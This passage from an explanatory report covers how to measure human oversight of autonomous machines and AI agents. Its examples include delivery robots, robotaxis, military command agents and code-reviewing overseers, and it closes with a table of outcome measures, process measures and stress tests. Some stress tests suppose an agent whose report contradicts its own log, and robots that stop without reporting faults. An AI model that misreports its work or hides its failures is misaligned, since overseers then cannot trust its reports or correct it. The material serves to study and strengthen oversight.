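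Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included a score for the AI alone. The other 91% can show that the AI helped the person, but not whether the person improved on the AI's score. For a highly autonomous system, an employer usually has to determine whether adding a person helps.

The answer may also change when something breaks. In this invented example, a machine sorts parcels and a person can correct it. The table gives the share of parcels that go to the right place, first in normal conditions and then when a faulty scanner misreads labels.

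| | Normal conditions | Faulty scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 98% | 40% |
| Person alone | 90% | 85% |
| Both together | 97% | 70% |

The person lowers accuracy by one percentage point in normal conditions and raises it by 30 points during a fault. If the fault affects 1% of parcels, overall accuracy is 97.4% for the machine alone and 96.7% for the two together. These averages don't show that the right choice depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The company should remove the person if all errors count equally, but keep them if an error during a fault does more than about 3.3 times as much damage as an ordinary one.

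The table also shows that during a fault, the person and scanner together do 15 points worse than the person alone, presumably because the scanner's wrong answers mislead the person. A warning to ignore the scanner could recover much of that loss. Without the person-alone condition, the company might see only the 30-point gain and be satisfied.

People do not always improve results in unfamiliar conditions, although handling such conditions is a common reason for keeping them. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that used examples unlike the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. An employer should therefore test how much people contribute when faults occur, instead of assuming that they help.

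Some of these comparisons are impossible in real operations. Nobody can fly 100 drones by hand, and a robotaxi company cannot responsibly cut off its remote assistants to measure how the software does without them. Researchers can create these conditions in a simulator. The company can also record what the software would have done without a remote assistant's answer and ask experts to judge the likely result. Those judgments become unreliable beyond the first few seconds after the decision, because other drivers would have reacted differently to what the software did.

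### The Seoul figure of 99.2%

Companies rarely publish such comparisons, and more often give a single figure for how much a machine does by itself. In December 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reported on robots that deliver groceries in Seoul for Baemin, a South Korean delivery platform. The headline refers to journeys, but the article says the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention.

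On a 2-kilometre trip, 0.8% of the distance is 16 metres, about the width of a large road. If a person had to steer a robot across one such road on every trip, the robots would cover 99.2% of their distance alone but complete no trip without help.

The figure comes from a company statement. Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, attributes it to Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin. Neither Lee nor Lim cites a study or explains what counts as an intervention. In August, the company's head of robotics had already given a figure of about 99% in an interview with 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. A later retelling, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), distorts the figure in the opposite direction from Lee's headline. Its headline adds that staff steer the robot through "every crosswalk", which is not in Lee's report.

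The percentage also gives little information about the operators' work. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which leaves about 56 kilometres with human help. That distance could consist of 5,600 interventions of 10 metres each, or about 13 for each hour that the service runs, but it could also consist of 280 interventions of 200 metres each, or fewer than one an hour. A ten-minute wait for help would not affect the percentage, because the robot covers no distance while it stands still.

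Another problem is that the share can rise because people watch less. When the service began in February 2025, one operator continuously watched two or three robots. The number of robots per operator rose to more than ten by April 2026 and is now above 20, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). Lee reports that the monitoring system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs intervention. This is a sensible response to the limits of human attention, but if a robot makes a mistake without alerting an operator, the distance it then covers may count as autonomous.

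Published figures may also leave out some of the people involved. Researchers doing fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found staff quietly following delivery robots that seemed to be travelling alone, and call this "staged autonomy". At one of two Seoul sites in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a company employee accompanied two to five robots and monitored them from a distance. The reports on Baemin mention only remote operators, but a figure given as a share of distance would be the same whether or not someone walked behind the robot.

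Woowa Brothers also released more useful figures. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level, but without the starting level, readers can't tell whether they fell from eight to one or from 0.8 to 0.1. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%. Distance and pickup time are closer to what customers care about. Judging joint performance would also require the number of failed deliveries, collisions and blocked pavements, and the hours that all staff worked.

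### Interventions, approvals and response times

Interventions per mile avoids one weakness of the distance share, because a short intervention counts as much as a long one. But it also counts helpful and harmful interventions the same. A company can improve the figure by driving more easy miles or by programming its vehicles to ask for help less often. In the Austin school-bus case, the robotaxi would have scored better on this measure if it had driven past the bus without asking for help.

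Interventions per mile can also mislead staffing decisions. Suppose new software cuts interventions per mile by a third and makes the robots 50% faster. Each robot then covers one and a half times as many miles an hour but needs two-thirds as many interventions per mile, so the operator is as busy as before. Interventions per hour would be a better guide to staffing. For safety, a company should count how many interventions prevented harm, how many caused it, and how many should have happened but didn't.

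A high approval rate is compatible with both careful and careless review, as already seen with coding agents. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 and a careless one who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless reviewer catches only about one dangerous request on average. Planting known errors and counting hits and false alarms, as in signal detection, would distinguish the two reviewers.

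Time to respond usually runs from the machine's request to the person's answer. This leaves out the time the machine took to detect that it needed help, which can be the more serious delay. Response time is also hard to interpret unless the company knows how long the person had to answer. An eight-second response is soon enough if the vehicle can wait 30 seconds, but too late if it can wait only five. A more informative measure is the share of requests that receive a correct answer in time, with separate figures for urgent requests.

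### Four conditions for overseeing military agents

Military command makes these problems harder, because an agent's output may affect many units before anyone can judge it. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what tests could justify such a promise.

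Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. For example, testers usually assume that a system stays the same until someone updates it, but an agent with a memory changes as it works. Last month's results may therefore no longer describe it, even if the software version is the same. The researchers want test evidence to expire under stated conditions and testing to continue after the system enters service.

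One of the eight assumptions is that people can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues argue that having a person nominally in the loop does not establish this. They consider oversight effective when the operator is aware of the situation, can predict what the system will do, has time to intervene and has a manageable workload.

A system can fail on any one of these. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the battlefield and hands it to the next officer on watch. The picture mixes observations with the agent's inferences, with no labels to tell them apart. The officer may be able to describe the picture perfectly but not know how much of it to believe, so their awareness is worse than it seems.

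In another scenario, an agent changes the priorities of several units. It may have received new intelligence, or it may have misunderstood what the commander wants. The new list of priorities looks the same in both cases, so the officer cannot predict what the agent will do next, even with plenty of time and only one agent to watch.

In a third scenario, an agent reassigns tasks whenever a unit's status changes, so the pace of events determines how many decisions each officer has to check. Officers have the least time for each decision when the fighting is most intense. Approval rates may also rise. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why.

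The paper identifies these conditions but does not test them. Richard and colleagues explain that testing would require experiments with people, which were outside their review, and a stable measure of the agent's own performance to compare people's reliance against. A tester could start with existing methods, such as SAGAT or SPAM questions to measure awareness. For predictability, the tester can ask officers to write down what they expect the agent to do next and compare this with what it does.

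The tester can measure time by planting an error and recording when its first sign appears, when the officer acts, and when the harm would become irreversible. If the sign appears after 20 seconds and the harm becomes irreversible after 60, an officer who needs 35 seconds to act has five to spare. The tester can measure load by increasing the number of decisions until officers start to miss planted errors, and by using a workload scale to look for strain before that point.

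The results for each condition should stay separate, because a good score on one condition cannot make up for failing another. An officer who understands everything but has no time to act cannot stop the error. If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the average score is 90%, but all four hold together only about 66% of the time.

Tests also need many repetitions because agents can behave differently each time they do the same task. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. One successful exercise with an officer and one failed exercise without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the officer helped.

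### Matching measures to roles

The table proposes measures for four roles. The outcome measure shows whether the arrangement works and, where possible, compares it with the machine working alone. The process measure helps explain the outcome, and the stress test creates conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. The numbers in the stress tests are starting points that an employer should adjust to the actual system.

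| Role | Outcome measure | Process measure | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitor, such as a safety driver in a test car | Harmful faults per 10,000 hours that neither the machine nor the monitor stopped, compared with a simulation of the machine alone | Hits and false alarms on planted faults, reported separately for early and late in the shift | After two uneventful hours in a simulator, introduce a fault that triggers no alarm |
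| On-request assistant, such as a robotaxi adviser | Share of requests that end safely without blocking traffic, compared with what the car would have done without an answer | Share of correct answers given in time, with dangerous errors, needless delays and justified refusals counted separately | After 50 easy requests, show a scene in which the car has misidentified an object and the obvious answer is wrong |
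| Fleet manager, such as an operator of 20 delivery robots | Deliveries completed on time and without harm per hour of staff work, including staff on the street | Time robots spend waiting, divided into problems nobody has noticed and problems in the queue | Send five times the usual number of requests while four robots stop without reporting a fault |
| Agent overseer, such as a programmer who reviews an agent's code | Serious errors per 1,000 changes that reach customers, compared with automated checks alone | Share of planted errors the overseer rejects for the right reason, and share of sound changes they reject | Submit a change that passes every test but breaks an unstated requirement, with a report that contradicts the agent's log |
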